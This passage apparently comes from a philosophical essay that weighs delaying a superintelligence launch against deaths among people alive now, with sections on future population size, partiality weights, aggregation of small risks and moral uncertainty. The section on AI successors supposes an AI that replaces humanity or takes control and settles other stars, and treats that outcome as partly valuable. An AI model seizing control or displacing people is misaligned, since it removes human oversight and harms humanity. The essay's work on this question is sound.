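Pandemics threaten future people too, so even an impartial decision-maker should stop waiting once another year adds more danger than it removes. Raising the weight on people now alive from 1 to 500 therefore changes the best time to stop waiting by only seven years. But at the present rate, more than 400 million people would die in those seven years.

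### How many future people there will be

N is the least certain number in the calculation. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) gets the familiar 100 trillion by assuming that 11 billion people live in each century for a million years. Only about 100 billion people have lived so far, and at 11 billion per century, another 100 billion would take about 900 years. If humanity lasts as long as the typical gap between mass extinctions, N is about 10¹⁶.

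Settling space would make N far larger. Newberry estimates 10²⁷ lives for the Solar System and 10³⁶ for the Milky Way. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. They don't think such a future is likely, but even a small chance of so many lives can account for nearly all of the average. Southan, summarising their paper, gets an expected 100 trillion lives from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion lives a century.

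The average can therefore be very different from what will probably happen. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists often overestimate the value of preventing a catastrophe, partly because they ignore background risk, meaning the dangers people will still face if they survive this one. If the 17% risk per century implied by Ord's figures never fell, humanity could expect only about 54 billion more lives. With c at 0.1 points, an impartial decision-maker would then be almost indifferent between waiting and launching.

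Falling birth rates could have a similar effect. Swanson and Tayman (2025) describe one scenario in which humanity dies out by 2394. Even if births stayed at today's 130 million a year until then, fewer than 50 billion people would be born.

Newberry replies that these possibilities can't reduce the average very much. A high risk of early extinction can remove at most the million years, whereas a safe and stable civilisation might last hundreds of millions. The average stays low only if one is nearly certain that humanity will never become safe. This is a good reply to someone who merely thinks extinction is likely, but it is less convincing when the average comes almost entirely from futures that nobody has much reason to expect.

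He also considers the Doomsday Argument, which treats each of us as a random person among everyone who will ever live. On that assumption, there is a 90% chance that we are not among the first tenth, which would mean that fewer than 900 billion people are still to come. With c at 0.1 points and 900 billion future people, the break-even weight is about 17. But the same reasoning gives a 1% chance that the total will be at least a hundred times the number so far, a 0.1% chance that it will be at least a thousand times, and so on without end. These chances shrink just slowly enough to make the average number of future people infinite. The argument is also highly controversial. Some philosophers reply that if more people live, you are more likely to be one of them, which cancels the effect.

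Someone who can't settle on one value of N could use a range. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a rule under which one option is better than another only if it is better on every estimate in the range. Suppose N is between 100 billion and 10¹⁶, and c is 0.1 points. An impartial decision-maker should still wait, because waiting is better at both ends of the range. With a weight of 500, the rule gives no answer, because the break-even value of N, 27 trillion, falls inside the range. Being partial can therefore make ignorance about the future matter more.

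### If AI systems live on after us

The calculation so far assumes that a catastrophe would end everything valuable. If AI successors would supply a share s of the future's lost value, N becomes (1 − s)N. Barnett's argument for faster AI amounts to the claim that s is close to 1.

With c at 0.1 points and 10¹⁶ future people, the break-even weight falls from 186,000 to 93,000 if s is 0.5, and to about 1,860 if s is 0.99. If s is exactly 1, future people drop out of the sum, so the partiality weight no longer matters. Delay is then better only if it saves more existing people than die because of it, which requires c to be above 0.75 points. If AI successors would suffer terribly, s is negative and the case for delay gets stronger.

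The largest estimates of N make it harder to set s at zero, because most of the lives they count belong to digital minds. Newberry thinks the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ lives if digital minds are included, a billion times as many as without them. It would be odd to count digital minds when humans create them but not when an AI that has replaced humans does. Humans might first find out whether such minds feel anything, but that justifies a lower s, not an s of zero.

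Greaves and MacAskill accept that an AI that took control might settle other stars and create a huge workforce of AI systems with moral status.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives every life the same value, which is doubtful if medicine after a launch lets people live for 1,400 years. Someone who dies waiting then loses 1,400 years, while each of the lives in N lasts about a century. Future people could live longer too, but a planet with room for 11 billion would then have room for fewer births. Counting years instead of lives divides the weight of the future by 14. With c at 0.1 points and 100 trillion future lives, the break-even weight falls from 1,860 to about 130. (It falls by less if the later years of a very long life are worth less than the earlier ones.)

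The figure for D is also too high, because superintelligence could not prevent every death. If it could prevent only half of them, delay would be better at any weight once c was above 0.37 points. Slow distribution of the cures doesn't lower D in the same way, since a year's delay pushes back every stage of the distribution by a year. The risk that the launch kills everyone does lower D, because the launch would then save nobody. If that risk is 20%, launching now saves about 50 million people in expectation, not 62 million, and delay is better at any weight once c is above 0.6 points.

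The most important assumption is that waiting lowers the risk at all. A pause might raise it, for example by giving the lead to a more careless developer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a year's delay cuts the risk by 0.5 points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 0.6 points. On average c is 0.06 points, and with 100 trillion future people the delay is better at any weight below about 1,050. If the two chances are equal, c is −0.05 points, and launching now is better for both existing and future people. So two completely impartial people could reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only slightly about what a pause would achieve.

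### Whether tiny chances add up

The calculation also assumes that small chances for a great many people can add up to outweigh certain deaths. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, challenges this even granting that future people have the same claims to help as we do. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either save ten dying patients or pay for research on AI security. The research would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in a country of 100 million from one in a million to one in two million. In expectation it saves 50 lives, 40 more than treating the patients.

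Many people think we should stop a train to save a man on the track, however many passengers we make late. They don't believe small complaints can add up to outweigh a man's life. Curran argues that anyone who thinks this should also want Arthur to save the patients. Each patient gains almost a whole life from the treatment, while each citizen gains a one-in-two-million chance of avoiding death.

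To judge whether a small claim can compete with a large one, she asks whether you may refuse to bear the smaller harm yourself to save someone else from the larger one. For example, if Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, he must cross to help, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. A claim to avoid such a small risk is therefore too weak to compete with a claim to avoid near-certain death, and she thinks this is true however many people share the weaker claim.

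There is no group of 50 people who would otherwise die, so Arthur can't weigh their deaths instead of each citizen's chances. The catastrophe either happens and kills all 100 million or doesn't happen and kills nobody. Arthur can't tell the patients that he let them die so that 50 others could live, because he will almost certainly have saved no one. Curran therefore reduces each of the 100 million claims according to how little the research changes the chance of death, which again makes them too weak.

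A critic could add up the 100 million claims at full strength and then reduce the total. She replies that a view which compares claims at full strength would forbid a new flight path that saves many travellers time, because of the tiny chance that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island.

The argument is strongest where c is tiny. With 10²⁴ future people and a weight of 500, cutting the risk by three in a hundred trillion would justify a delay that leads to 62 million deaths. That is very hard to believe, and Curran explains why we can reject it without denying that future people matter.

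But a cut of 0.1 points is 2,000 times as large as the one in Arthur's example. Harry should surely accept a one-in-two-million risk for the child, but one in a thousand is less clear, and few people would blame him for refusing one in twenty. A delay also harms some existing people much more than others. The average person now alive has a 0.75% chance of dying during the year but gets 0.1 points back from a safer launch, for a net loss of 0.65 points, only six or seven times what each future person gains. A man with advanced cancer may lose half his chance of survival, so if we compare claims one at a time, his is much stronger than any future person's.

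Governments also protect people from unlikely disasters, and most of us think they should. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing the ten million people in a city. A government can either protect the city or pay to cure one dying man, Donald. If different people's claims may not be added together, it seems the government must cure Donald, which is absurd.

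She replies, first, that a government deals with many such dangers, so its whole programme will almost certainly save someone. Second, a precaution such as an evacuation plan works when a volcano erupts, even though eruptions are rare, whereas we have little control over the distant future however long we wait. She admits that problems remain. If a programme had only a 70% chance of saving anyone, the strictest version of her view would still put Donald first.

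Delaying AI is only partly like protecting the city. The world may launch superintelligence only once, so there is no long series of launches over which precautions are almost sure to save someone. But if engineers used the delay to repair a known fault, their work would be more like an evacuation plan than an attempt to influence the year 10,000. Curran's argument is also about whom to help, but a company that launches a dangerous system creates the danger itself, unlike someone who pays for Donald's treatment.

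She doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. Some readers will conclude that small claims can add up after all. She herself suspects that no consistent theory can justify both saving the man on the track and guarding against catastrophes.

### When someone is unsure which view is right

Someone who has read the arguments about population ethics may not know whether extinction would deprive future people of anything. Let q be the probability she gives to a person-affecting view, and suppose that otherwise she would count everyone equally. If she weights each view by its probability, future people count for 1 − q as much as existing people. That is the same as a partiality weight of

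k = 1/(1 − q).

Being 90% sure of the person-affecting view gives a weight of 10, and being 99% sure gives 100. With c at 0.1 points and 10¹⁶ future people, she should launch only if she is at least 99.9995% sure of the view, and nobody could reasonably be that sure about a disputed question in philosophy. With 100 billion future people, being 46% sure is enough. So she may have good reason to act as if she favoured the living, even if she favours no one.

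This method lets a view determine her decision because its numbers are large, even if she thinks it almost certainly false. It also assumes that a life saved has the same value on both views, although they may have no common scale. She could instead follow the view she finds most likely, but then a shift in her confidence from 49% to 51% would reverse her decision, and the less likely view would have no influence.

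Bostrom suggests that a person-affecting view might be one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each view has seats in proportion to its probability. If the members can bargain, they may reach a better outcome than a straight vote would. Suppose delaying the launch by a month would cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points. About 5.2 million people would die waiting, and the lower risk would save 4.2 million existing people in expectation, a net loss of about a million existing lives. If there would be 100 trillion future people, the delay would also save 50 billion of them in expectation. The members who represent future people could therefore offer to save a million living people by other means in exchange for the delay.

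Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with anti-malarial bed nets at about $4,000, so the offer might cost about $4 billion. The real cost would be higher, because malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year and other treatments are more expensive. The people saved would also not be the ones who died during the month, so members who care about each person's claim separately might still refuse. A whole year's delay with c at 0.1 points would be much harder to compensate for, because existing people would lose about 54 million lives on balance, many times more than cheap treatments could save in a year.
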